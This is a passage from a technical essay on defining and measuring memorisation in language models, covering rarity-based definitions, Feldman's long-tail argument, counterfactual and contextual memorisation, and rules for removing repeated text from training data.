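About 92,000 strings in the example occur twice, nearly all of them from the more common group. For strings seen once, the formula gives an average rate of 0.27 per million, which is also correct, but no string in the example has that rate. About a quarter of the strings seen once have a rate almost four times the average, and the rest have a rate 270,000 times lower than the average. Good-Turing estimation can therefore be used to estimate how much rare material a corpus contains, but not to determine whether a given string is part of it.

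Grouping strings by kind helps to estimate how rare a string is. Suppose the million documents contain 100,000 phone numbers that occur once and 500 that occur twice. The average rate for a phone number seen once is then 0.01 per million documents. If the same documents contain 1,000 proverbs that occur once and 800 that occur twice, the average rate for a proverb seen once is 1.6 per million, which is 160 times higher. We can reasonably treat the phone number as rare and the proverb as common, although both occurred once. But someone has to choose the groups, and a switchboard number would still be grouped with phone numbers that are much rarer.

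All of this assumes that documents are independent draws. The pages with the watch spam are not independent, so its high count is weak evidence about what next year's web will contain.

### Which distribution?

Even with unlimited data, *q*(*s*) has no single value until we decide which distribution we mean. There are at least three candidates.

| | The web as crawled | The deduplicated corpus | The text people want modelled |
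|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of Genesis | Common | One copy, or none | Common |
| Watch spam | Common | One copy, or none | Absent |
| Private phone number | Rare | Rare | Absent |

If the distribution is the web as crawled, reciting the spam isn't memorisation, because the spam is common there, which was Olah's difficulty with the argument from frequency. If the distribution is the text people want modelled, the spam has a probability near zero, so a model that recites it has memorised it. That agrees with intuition, but nobody can sample from this distribution. GPT-2's creators tried to approximate it by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to, and their corpus still included a dump of repeated links. The definition of unintended memorisation in *The Secret Sharer* similarly requires someone to decide what is irrelevant to the task, which is easy for a random number but harder for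 an advertisement.

Deduplication causes a different problem. If a developer keeps one copy of every repeated passage, the verse, the spam and the phone number each occur in one document, so *k* = 1 for all of them. A model that recited any of them would meet the strictest version of the *k*-eidetic definition. The model will recite them less often after deduplication, since Xiong and colleagues report evidence that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. But when it does recite one, the number of copies no longer helps to explain why.

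Documents in a deduplicated corpus are also not independent, because the developer keeps a passage only if no other copy has been kept. If a new document has to pass the same filter, it can't contain any long passage that is already in the training set. Every such passage then has zero probability of appearing in a fresh draw, and the rarity definition reduces to a test for word-for-word reproduction.

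One way round this is to count copies in the original crawl. That restores the verse's high frequency, but it weakens the reason for caring about frequency, which is that a model can learn from many copies how often people quote a verse. A model trained on one copy has little opportunity to learn this. If it recites the verse anyway, it is relying on one document, however popular the verse is elsewhere. A high *q*(*s*) is therefore not enough to show that a model has generalised.

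Counting independent sources instead of pages is more promising, since Genesis has thousands of sources and the spam has one. Google's tests of Smart Compose similarly aimed to ensure that the model learned only phrases that several users had written. Google knew which user had written each email, but Carlini and colleagues note in the GPT-2 study that web pages have no such labels.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

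Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a good learner often has to memorise rare material. The rarity definition, by contrast, suggests that a model gains nothing general by doing so. Feldman's argument is about classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to examples such as photographs, and it has five premises.

1. The data consist of many subpopulations with a long tail of frequencies. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from many angles, and most combinations are rare.
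2. The learner doesn't know in advance which subpopulations are common.
3. It can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen a member, but one labelled member helps it with the others.
4. In a sample of *n* examples, many subpopulations have exactly one. From that example, the learner can't tell whether the subpopulation has a frequency near 1/*n* or is so rare that it will probably never come up again.
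5. Subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n* together make up a substantial share of future examples.

The learner should therefore fit the label of every example that is alone in its subpopulation. Some of these labels will be useless, but the learner can't identify which, and if it skipped them all, it would get the useful ones wrong. When the rest of the data don't reveal such a label, the learner can fit it only by memorising it.

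Feldman's theorem puts a price on each label the learner fails to fit:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

Here τ<sub>1</sub> is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once, the same kind of quantity that Good-Turing estimation provides. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random, then

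$$\tau_1 = \frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Feldman calculates this for *n* = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and getting one of these wrong adds about 0.47/*n* to the learner's error. With ten equally likely labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so guessing on all of these examples adds 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15%.

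The mixture of one-in-a-million and one-in-a-trillion strings has the same form as another of Feldman's examples. If each string has one of two labels, assigned at random, the best learner is wrong 34% of the time, because it has to guess the label of every string missing from the sample. If it also guesses on the strings seen once, its error rises to 43%. A learner given the true rates could ignore 500,000 of the 684,000 strings seen once with almost no increase in error. Without those rates, it has to memorise all 684,000.

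The fifth premise is essential. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/*n*, nearly all examples seen once come from subpopulations that won't recur, and Feldman shows that ignoring those examples barely increases error on new data.

Errors in the data complicate the argument. Memorising the wrong label for a photograph of a common bird can do harm, but the error is easy to spot because many similar photographs are labelled correctly. When the bird is very unusual, there are no similar photographs to check against. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) write in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations. Fitting the label is still best if it is more likely to be right than any other. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that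 memorising errors may make a model worse when there are many of them.

The theory also predicts that limiting memorisation, for example to protect privacy, reduces accuracy more for groups with fewer examples. In one of Feldman's calculations, halving the learner's ability to memorise labels adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for a group with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

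### Testing the theory on photographs

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument by training thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of a dataset. For each training image, they compared the classifiers that had trained on it with those that hadn't. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that classifiers labelled the image correctly at least 30 percentage points more often if they had trained on it.

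Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images were therefore useful, although the difference is modest. They looked like a mixture of unusual examples, ambiguous ones and mistakes, as the theory predicts.

The researchers then looked for pairs in which memorising one training image clearly helped with one test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. In 1,298 cases, only one training image had a large effect on the test image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, removing the training images from such pairs reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the paired test images dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the rest of the test set hardly changed. The second result is more informative,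 because some drop on the paired images was inevitable after the researchers had chosen the training images for their effect on this same test set.

Some of the benefit came from duplicates. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, which Feldman and Zhang attribute to how people collected the data. In those cases, memorisation helped because the test set contained nearly the same picture. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4. Most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from one series, so they are better evidence that a memorised example can help with new ones.

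### Storing a whole example

Memorising a label that picks one class out of 100 takes less than 7 bits, whereas 50 tokens of original prose carry about 150 bits. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) extended the argument from labels to whole examples in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, using a simplified version of next-token prediction.

In their task, each subpopulation has its own random reference string of *d* bits. A training example gives the subpopulation's number, its reference string up to a random point, and the next bit. Noise may flip some of the bits. At test time, the model receives the beginning of another string from the same subpopulation and has to predict the next bit.

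The test can stop at any point, so any bit in the training example might turn out to be the answer. A learner with one example from a subpopulation can't discard any part of it without losing accuracy. In the version without noise, if the learner's error on such a subpopulation is within ε of the lowest possible, its model must hold at least

$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits of information about the example, where *h*(*p*) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability *p*. For a reference string of 1,000 bits and an ε of one percentage point, this is about 430 bits, when the average example is only about 500 bits long.

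With noise, the learner can't tell which bits are wrong, so it has to store the errors too. Brown and colleagues therefore describe some of the memorised information as irrelevant. A near-optimal model contains information about which bits the noise flipped in a particular example, which no one could work out from the reference strings alone. The result holds for any learning method, so a better training algorithm can't avoid this memorisation. With many examples from every subpopulation, however, the learner can average out the errors and no longer needs to store any single example.

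*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) gives a related proof that memorisation is necessary when only one relevant example is available.

### From the theorems to real text

These results make it plausible that good language models have to memorise some rare text. A single page may be the only training document about a small village or an obscure programming library, and a model that ignores it will do worse on later questions about that subject. The long-tail argument depends on how often the subject comes up, which can be more than once even if the page's exact text is unique. The rarity definition depends only on the string, so a model can count as having memorised the page even when doing so improves its predictions on fresh text.

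*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) set out to test Feldman's theory on language tasks rather than images, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine memorised rare items to handle cases they haven't seen. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that memorising an exception can protect a rule. For example, a model that stores the penguin separately doesn't have to distort what it has learned about other birds.

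But the proofs don't transfer directly to natural language, because they assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a great simplification. A model can infer a good deal about one village from pages about others. Brown and colleagues expect a weaker result to hold if useful and irrelevant details are mixed in a way the learner can't separate.

In text, a learner can often separate strings that are likely to recur from those that aren't, because a string's form may give a strong clue to its subpopulation's frequency. Feldman's fourth premise assumes that a single example gives no such clue. A model trained on many web pages could learn that a sentence after "as the proverb goes" tends to recur and that the digits after "call me on" usually don't. This amounts to estimating separate rates for proverbs and phone numbers. An ideal learner could then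 skip most private numbers with little loss of accuracy, so Feldman's theory doesn't show that a good language model has to memorise them.

Classifiers and language models also differ in the penalty for fitting useless examples. A classifier loses nothing by memorising the label of a photograph that will never recur. But if a language model learned to follow "My phone number is" with one particular number 99% of the time, all other numbers would share the remaining 1%, adding about 6.6 bits to the loss whenever a different number followed. The model can avoid this by producing the number only after the owner's name and address, but then memorising it helps only if someone copies the page.

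### How the five strings fare

Reciting the opening of Genesis is not memorisation under the rarity definition, because the passage is common both on the web and in the text people want modelled. An unusual translation that occurs in one document is rare, so reciting it would count as memorisation, even if the model had pieced most of it together from the usual wording.

The watch spam counts as generalisation if the distribution is the web as crawled, but as memorisation if the distribution is the text people want modelled. It would also count as memorisation, with a *k* of 1, if we counted operators instead of pages.

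The definition was made for cases like the private phone number, which it counts as memorised if the model predicts it well. Exposure can detect weaker traces of memorisation. Suppose a model gives each of the ten correct digits a probability of 0.4 but prefers a wrong digit at one position. Greedy decoding then misses the number. But if the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other digits, only one of the ten billion possible numbers ranks above the true one, and the exposure is 32.2 bits out of a possible 33.2.

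Under this definition, a model that recites the numbers from 1 to 1000 hasn't memorised them, even if it is using a stored copy, because the sequence is common. The opposite mistake is worse, where a model is counted as having memorised a string it could have worked out. If one training document contains a list of a thousand numbers starting at 48,213, that list is extremely rare, but a model that can count will predict it almost perfectly and so count as having memorised it. Measures such as the prior-aware ratio and contextual memorisation allow for rare strings that are easy to predict by comparing the model's prediction with how well it could have predicted the string without storing it.

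The rental agreement as a whole meets the third condition, but a model that had never seen it might still predict most of its tokens from other agreements. A model that completes the standard clauses has generalised, so the definition gives a sensible answer only for the parts that make the page rare, such as the tenant's name and address. If the model supplies those, it has memorised them.

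## Leaving one document out of training

The rarity definition treats the list of numbers starting at 48,213 as memorised even if the model produced it by counting. To avoid this mistake, we can ask how well the model would have continued the list if it had been trained without the document containing that list. A model that can count would have done just as well, so it hasn't memorised the list.

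Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this question into a measure, using a formula that Feldman had devised for classifiers. Let *S* be a random sample of documents from a corpus, *A*(*S*) the model that results from training on it, and *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) that model's performance on document *x*. The counterfactual memorisation of *x* is

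$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

The first term is the average performance on *x* of models trained on it, and the second is the average for models that weren't. Both averages are taken over the random samples and the randomness in training, such as the choice of initial weights.

Researchers estimate the two averages as Feldman and Zhang did for photographs, by training many models, each on its own random sample. For a given document, let *I* be the set of models whose sample included it and *O* the set of those whose sample left it out. If *f*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th model, the estimate is

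$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(x)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}M(f_i,x)-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}M(f_i,x)$$

The same set of models can be used to test every document, because each document splits the set differently into models trained on it and models trained without it. Comparing just two models whose training data differ by one document would not work, because chance differences between training runs would hide the document's effect.

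### Four hundred models per corpus

Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents each from RealNews, C4 and the English part of Wiki-40B. For each corpus they trained 400 models with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent for about 300. Each model went through its sample 60 times, which made the total training for one corpus equal to 6,000 passes over all the documents.

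The researchers measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct, given the true preceding text. A score of 0.65 therefore means that training on a document raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A RealNews report about employers' discrimination against Jewish applicants, typed entirely in capitals, had that score. A soup recipe scored 0.58, and a story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Two notices about new stock options, which differed mainly in the company, the dates and the prices, each scored only 0.04.

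The models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly on the RealNews documents they had trained on and 31.1% on validation documents. A document outside a model's sample is in effect held out, so the average counterfactual memorisation score must be roughly the difference, 0.165. Counterfactual memorisation is thus the gap between training and held-out performance, broken down by document. It improves on the document-level gap by comparing each document with itself, so there is no need to find held-out documents of equal difficulty.

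The estimates are stable, since rankings of documents based on 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.99 with rankings based on all 400. But 60 passes is far more than normal, and accuracy on validation documents began to fall after about five. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, warn that experiments with repeated fine-tuning overestimate how much private data leaks from models that train in a single pass. The same objection applies to 60 passes over a small sample, so the scores are a better guide to which documents are easy to memorise than to how much a large model would memorise.

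A document can score low because models predict it well whether or not they trained on it, or because they predict it badly either way. Zhang and colleagues found many badly formatted and foreign-language texts that even the models trained on them had failed to learn. To separate easy documents from hard ones, they plotted each score against the sum of the two average accuracies. Documents of medium difficulty had the highest scores.

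### Why duplicates lower the score

About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate in the corpus. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores. The correlation was moderate (−0.39), with the number of near-duplicates accounting for about 15% of the variation in scores. In tests of verbatim recitation, by contrast, text with more duplicates is more likely to be recited.

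Duplicates lower the score because leaving out one copy rarely leaves out the text. Suppose a text has *k* copies in the corpus and each model trains on a random quarter of the documents. A model whose sample lacks one particular copy also lacks the other *k* − 1 with probability

$$0.75^{\,k-1}$$

If a text appears in two documents, 75% of the models trained without one of them did not train on the text at all. If it appears in ten, that share falls to about 8%, and the other 92% trained on the text in another document.

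How far the score falls depends on how many copies of a passage a model needs to learn it. Suppose a model gets 30% of the passage's tokens right before learning it and all of them afterwards, so learning adds 0.70. If one copy is enough, the score is 0.70 × 0.75<sup>*k*−1</sup>. If the model needs five, a given copy makes a difference only when the sample contains exactly four of the others.

| Copies in the corpus | Score if one copy is enough | Score if five copies are needed |
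|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 17 | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The middle column is probably closer to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where a model was trained on each document in its sample 60 times. The right-hand column is closer to ordinary training, where a model usually learns little from one exposure to a document. In that column, a text with one copy and a text with a hundred both score about zero, and texts with an intermediate number of copies score highest.

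The counterfactual memorisation score of a repeated text also depends on the fraction of documents each model trains on. If a text has ten copies and a model's training sample leaves one out, the probability that it also leaves out the other nine is 0.08 when each model trains on a quarter of the documents and 0.002 when each trains on half. The probability is zero when researchers remove only one document.

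### A correct verdict or a blind spot?

Zhang and colleagues wanted repeated text to score low. They compare their aim to the distinction in psychology between episodic memory, which holds particular events, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. They would like language models to have only semantic memory. They count knowing a widely copied text as general knowledge, because the model didn't need any single document to learn it.

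This is reasonable when the concern is one document's contribution. If a thousand websites carry a press release, the owner of one site can't complain that the model learned it there, and the model would still learn it if that site were removed from the training data.

But a model may have memorised a text even when its score is low. If a private letter appears on ten websites, the model may be able to recite it because of those copies, yet each copy may score near zero because leaving it out still leaves the other nine in training. Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. In the middle column of the table, ten copies have a combined score of 0.53, less than the 0.70 of a text with a single copy.

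Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 times on random halves of a set of questions and answers. The set contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, whose answers differed by a token or so. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.495 for a record with near-duplicates. Despite these lower memorisation scores, the records with near-duplicates were about five times as extractable. When prompted with the questions, the models produced answers that scored 0.363 for these records on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original answers that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.070 for the unique records.

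The model evidently kept learning from further copies of a record after the first. Near-duplicates in groups of five kept 35% of the unique records' score. If one copy had been enough to learn a record fully, their score would have dropped much further, because the other four are all missing from a half-size sample only 6% of the time.

A remedy is to measure how training on one document affects predictions of another, which researchers call counterfactual influence. The formula is the same, except that the document left out of training is different from the one used for testing. Zhang and colleagues found a news report in the RealNews validation set with the same text as a training document. Training on that document improved accuracy by 0.378 on both copies, so the models had learned the text regardless of which document contained it.

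Meeus and colleagues propose looking at the influence of every training document on the target. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, while for a record with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3. The method also found natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, including a pair in which both pictures had almost exactly the same effect on predictions of one of them. However, the method will work only for small groups of near-duplicates. With ten thousand copies of the watch spam, almost every sample contains thousands of them, so no single copy has a measurable influence on any other.

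### The best prediction without the string

Ghosh and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, called contextual memorisation, which builds on their example of the German and English speakers who learn the same German paragraph by heart. Its baseline is the best prediction a model can make by learning the language from other strings, to allow for fluency.

Let *D* be a training set containing the string *s*, and *D′* the same set without it. If *L*<sub>e</sub>(*D*, *s*) is the loss on *s* after *e* passes over *D*, the score is

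$$\text{mem}_{\text{ctx}}(s,e)=\frac{\min_{j}L_j(D',s)-L_e(D,s)}{\min_{j}L_j(D',s)}$$

The minimum is over all passes *j* of the training run without *s*, and a negative score counts as zero. Ghosh and colleagues' version of counterfactual memorisation instead uses *L*<sub>e</sub>(*D′*, *s*), the loss on *s* after the same number of passes in the run without it. That loss typically falls while the model is learning the language and rises once the model begins to overfit the other strings.

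Suppose that early in training the loss on a string is 2.4 bits per token with the string in the training set and 2.8 without it. The counterfactual score is 0.14. But if the loss without the string later falls to a low of 2.0, the model may only be learning sooner what it could have learned from other strings, so the contextual score is zero. Late in training, the loss might be 0.5 with the string and 3.0 without it. The counterfactual score is then 0.83, but the contextual score is 0.75 because it is calculated from the low of 2.0 instead of the current 3.0. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score, since the lowest loss without the string is at most the current one. If the loss without the string falls steadily during a single pass through the data, the two scores are equal at the end.

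The formula doesn't fully capture the example of the two speakers. Suppose the German speaker would have needed 1 bit per letter to guess the paragraph and the English speaker 4 bits. If both now recite it perfectly, their losses are zero and both score 1, although the example was meant to show that the English speaker memorised more. Dividing by the baseline removes this difference, while the numerator alone preserves it, at 4 bits per letter against 1.

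To compare the measures, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on strings from artificial grammars. In one grammar, each symbol could expand in two ways, one of which had a probability of 95%, so some strings were much more frequent than others. They tracked three of these strings in Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. One measure counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2. By this measure, the most frequent string was memorised first, after 6 passes, and the other two after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed the order, with the rarest string memorised first.

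The effect of duplicates that Zhang and colleagues found cannot explain this reversal, because Ghosh and colleagues removed every exact copy of a string from the comparison run. A frequent string used the grammar's common rules, which the model could still learn from other strings. Its loss on the frequent string was therefore already low without training on it, and a model that did train on it took longer to reach a lower loss. In a second artificial language, two of the strings tied on the counterfactual measure, so the reversal was not universal. But the measures also disagreed about when memorisation began in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text.

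The team treated the point where average loss on new strings was lowest as optimal learning. By the contextual measure, a model had by then memorised nearly all the training strings in a highly varied language and a sizeable share in a more repetitive one. They conclude that learning a language optimally involves memorising some strings. A model begins to memorise different strings at different times, and it memorises the first ones while its predictions for the language as a whole are still improving.

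This finding comes from experiments with particular training methods and does not prove that memorisation is necessary. The share of memorised strings includes any string whose training loss is even slightly below its baseline. The main experiments used at most 1,024 training strings and up to 50 passes. Some of the memorisation was avoidable. When the researchers temporarily dropped strings that the model already predicted well, contextual memorisation fell, while average loss on new strings was similar or lower. More training data also reduced contextual memorisation, because it improved the predictions a model could make without the string.

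### Estimates from fewer training runs

Retraining a large model hundreds of times is not feasible. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in language models, describes a version that needs only two training runs. Researchers split a corpus at random, train one model on each half and compare the two models' predictions on each document. Exactly one of the models has trained on any given document, and the difference between their predictions equals, on average, the document's counterfactual memorisation at a sampling rate of one half. However, the estimate for a single document is very noisy.

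Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, object to retraining for a different reason. Retraining averages over many models, so it measures what an architecture tends to memorise, but a person whose number has leaked wants to know whether one particular model memorised it. If only one training run in a hundred learns the number, the average memorisation is tiny, but the model from that run can still reveal the number.

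Their alternative needs only one training run with saved versions of the model. They borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups over time. Let *B* be a batch of training documents and *H* a set of held-out documents, with *L*<sub>before</sub> and *L*<sub>after</sub> their average losses just before the model trains on *B* and at some later point. The estimated memorisation is

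$$\big[L_{\text{before}}(B)-L_{\text{after}}(B)\big]-\big[L_{\text{before}}(H)-L_{\text{after}}(H)\big]$$

If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 on the batch and from 3.1 to 2.9 on the held-out documents, the estimate is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Comparing only the later losses would give 0.2, but half of that gap existed before the model saw the batch.

The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the two losses would have changed in parallel. This is a weaker assumption than that the two groups are equally hard to predict, but the method gives only an average for the batch and can't identify which documents the model memorised. König and colleagues add that methods based on a single run are prone to interference. All the documents change the same weights, so training on one can alter the model's predictions for another.

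Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, using versions saved every 1,000 updates. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, retained no detectable memory of earlier batches. Larger models retained more, and the remaining effect levelled off after about 25,000 further updates. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the batches seen near the end had the largest effects. The pattern in the model with 12 billion weights was predictable from the pattern in the model with 410 million.

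Lesci and colleagues also treat recitation tests as a shortcut for estimating the same causal quantity. If we assume that a model would never have produced a string without training on it, a successful recitation measures the effect of training. This assumption is reasonable for fifty tokens of original prose, but not for a sequence of consecutive numbers.

Randomised insertion, which Banaei and colleagues used on OLMo 2, avoids the assumption of parallel changes. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used it on a larger scale, training pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on the same web text. One model in each pair was also trained on book passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted a randomly assigned number of times from 0 to 256. For the same number of copies, models memorised a text less well when the corpus was larger, and they could forget texts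 that appeared only early in training. The researchers first removed web documents that matched the inserted texts, so a model that saw 256 copies of a text can be compared with one that saw none. This design avoids the blind spot for duplicates, but it works only for texts that researchers insert themselves.

### Results for the five strings

The opening of Genesis has a counterfactual score close to zero, because any large sample of the web contains other copies. The commenter would accept that result. Contextual memorisation gives the verse a high score if the comparison model trains without any copy, because a model can't predict the verse from knowledge of English alone.

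Ghosh and colleagues reached a different conclusion for much of the text that Pythia reproduces. They lacked the resources to retrain Pythia, so they tested OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different corpus, on 10,000 strings that a Pythia model had memorised. OLMo-1B predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly for about 52% of the strings. They took this as evidence that such strings are predictable from context. But their examples include a passage from the Acts of the Apostles and a software licence, both of which OLMo-1B had probably also seen in training.

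The watch spam, like the verse, has a counterfactual score of zero, even if the model reproduces the advertisement exactly. The spam comes from one source, but it fills ten thousand pages, and leaving out one of them changes nothing. To measure the spammer's effect on the model, a researcher would have to leave out all of the spammer's pages together.

The definition works well for the private phone number if the researcher scores only the digits. Models that haven't seen the number guess about one digit in ten correctly, so if training on the page leads models to recite the number, the score is 0.9. But averaged over a page of 500 tokens, those nine extra correct digits add only 0.018, half the score of a stock-options notice. A number the model sees only once in training would probably score low even on the digits, because the model is unlikely to learn it.

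The list of numbers from 1 to 1000 scores zero because models can count and because other documents contain the same list. The score doesn't show which reason explains the prediction. For the list starting at 48,213, the score correctly distinguishes a model that can count from one that needed the document.

The rental agreement as a whole also has a low score, but the model may still have memorised the tenant's details. C4, for example, contains automatically generated pages that invite a named person to register on a website for former pupils of a named school. Four of these pages scored between 0.02 and 0.04. The highest-scoring page has about 90 words, or perhaps 110 tokens, so its score of 0.037 means about four extra correct tokens. Most of the page is standard text, and a model can copy the person's name once it has appeared. The four tokens might therefore be most of the school's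 name, which is nearly all the private information left to learn.

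## Removing every copy of a string

Meeus and colleagues demonstrated that leaving out one document reveals little about a text with many copies or near-duplicates. The third participant in the January 2023 exchange had already noticed this weakness and suggested leaving out every document that contains a particular string, such as a quotation from the Bible.

We could go further and remove near-copies of the quotation, and eventually every document about a subject. The participant's example was removing every document about frogs, including those that never use the word "frog". If a model trained without these documents is bad at predicting text about frogs, this mostly shows that models learn about frogs by reading about them, which is generalisation.

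### A simple rule that does a lot of damage

The participant proposed to separate memorisation from generalisation by the complexity of the rule that selects which documents to remove. The model had memorised a set of texts if a very simple rule picks them out and removing them ruins its predictions on them. If the rule must itself generalise to find the texts, the model had generalised. The proposal also needs a cap on how much a rule may remove, because "remove every document that contains a certain common word" and "remove everything except the first document" are simple rules that ruin predictions without showing whether the model had memorised anything.

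This was an informal suggestion in a forum comment, but we can make it more exact. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that results from training on a set of documents *D*, and *L*(*A*(*D*), *T*) its loss on a set of target texts *T*. If *D*<sub>r</sub> is what remains after applying a rule *r*, the damage is

$$\Delta_r(T)=L\big(A(D_r),T\big)-L\big(A(D),T\big)$$

Among the rules that pick out *T*, we then look for the shortest one that removes at most a share *c* of the training tokens and does at least *d* bits of damage:

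$$K(T)=\min\{\,|r| : \text{share removed}\le c,\ \Delta_r(T)\ge d\,\}$$

Here |*r*| is the length of the rule in bits. A low *K* indicates memorisation and a high *K* indicates generalisation, with no natural boundary between them.

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 100,000 of them contain the opening of Genesis. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a rule that identifies these documents by quoting 20 tokens of the passage takes about 310 bits. Listing them by number would take about 1.5 million bits. The rule can be this short only because the documents share a string. Identifying a single document by its number takes 30 bits, so the test that leaves out one document is a special case with a very simple rule.

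The rule for frogs is longer than the two words "about frogs", because it must include a program that decides which documents are about frogs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built such a program for medicine, using a network with 224 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 3.6 billion bits. A plain list of the frog documents would be shorter. If a million of the billion documents are about frogs, listing them takes about 11 million bits, which is still about 37,000 times the length of the rule for Genesis. There may be a much shorter rule that nobody has thought of, so in practice we can only put an upper limit on *K*.

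### A verse, a template and frogs

The criterion gives a clear result for the verse because the rule is short, it removes one document in 10,000, and a model trained without the verse can't reproduce it.

Removing a family of rental agreements written from one template takes a slightly longer rule, such as quoting five standard phrases and removing any document that contains at least three of them. At ten tokens per phrase, this rule takes about 800 bits. Without these documents, the model would probably lose much of its ability to complete the standard clauses, although it would still learn some of the wording from agreements based on other templates. By this criterion, the model had memorised the template. But having learned the template also helps it predict agreements outside its training data, so one could equally say that it had generalised from some tenants to others.

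The criterion is flawed because it would count almost everything the model knew about frogs as memorised. A rule that removes every document containing the letters "frog" takes only a few dozen bits, far fewer than the rule for Genesis. It would catch most documents about frogs and leave the model with little knowledge of the animal.

Rathi and Radford's results show why this is the wrong answer. They removed medical text from the training data, then tested their models on other medical articles and exam questions. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted the articles only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It also scored around chance on two medical exams. Removing the text made the model worse at predicting new text, so it had lost general knowledge.

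One way to fix the criterion is to count damage only on the tokens quoted in the rule, and to require that predictions elsewhere stay about the same. Removing the verse then qualifies as a test of memorisation because it mostly damages predictions of the verse, but removing every page with the word "frog" doesn't, because it also damages predictions in sentences about tadpoles and ponds. The fix narrows the criterion to texts that share wording.

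### How much may a rule remove?

No value of the cap *c* is obviously right. The opening of Genesis in the example occurs in about 0.01% of documents and the wedding spam in C4 in about 0.02%, so both would fall under almost any cap. A whole subject might exceed it, since Rathi and Radford's medical filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on how strict they made it.

As a control, researchers can train another model after removing the same amount of text at random. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) did this with a model trained on English and then on Persian. Removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of certain facts cut 8.50% of the Persian tokens and lowered one measure of recall to 24.4%, about the same as the English model's 24.1%. Removing 7.79% of the tokens at random left accuracy almost unchanged. The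 drop must therefore come from the missing facts, not the smaller amount of text.

This control also rules out "remove everything except the first document", because keeping one random document would do just as much harm. But it doesn't rule out removing every document that contains "the", because a model trained on even a small random sample of English would know the word far better than a model that had never seen it. The criterion therefore still needs a cap, which someone has to choose.

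### The substring as the unit

The commenter replied that documents are an odd unit of analysis. Developers usually join documents and cut the result into pieces that fit the model's input, so a training example may contain parts of several documents. A document of 1,000 tokens is also 1,000 separate tasks of predicting a token from those before it, and a model could memorise the answer to any one of them without memorising the others.

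The commenter's suggestion was to keep the documents but make no training updates for the tokens in the repeated string. If *K* is now the set of positions outside the string, the training loss for a document becomes

$$-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

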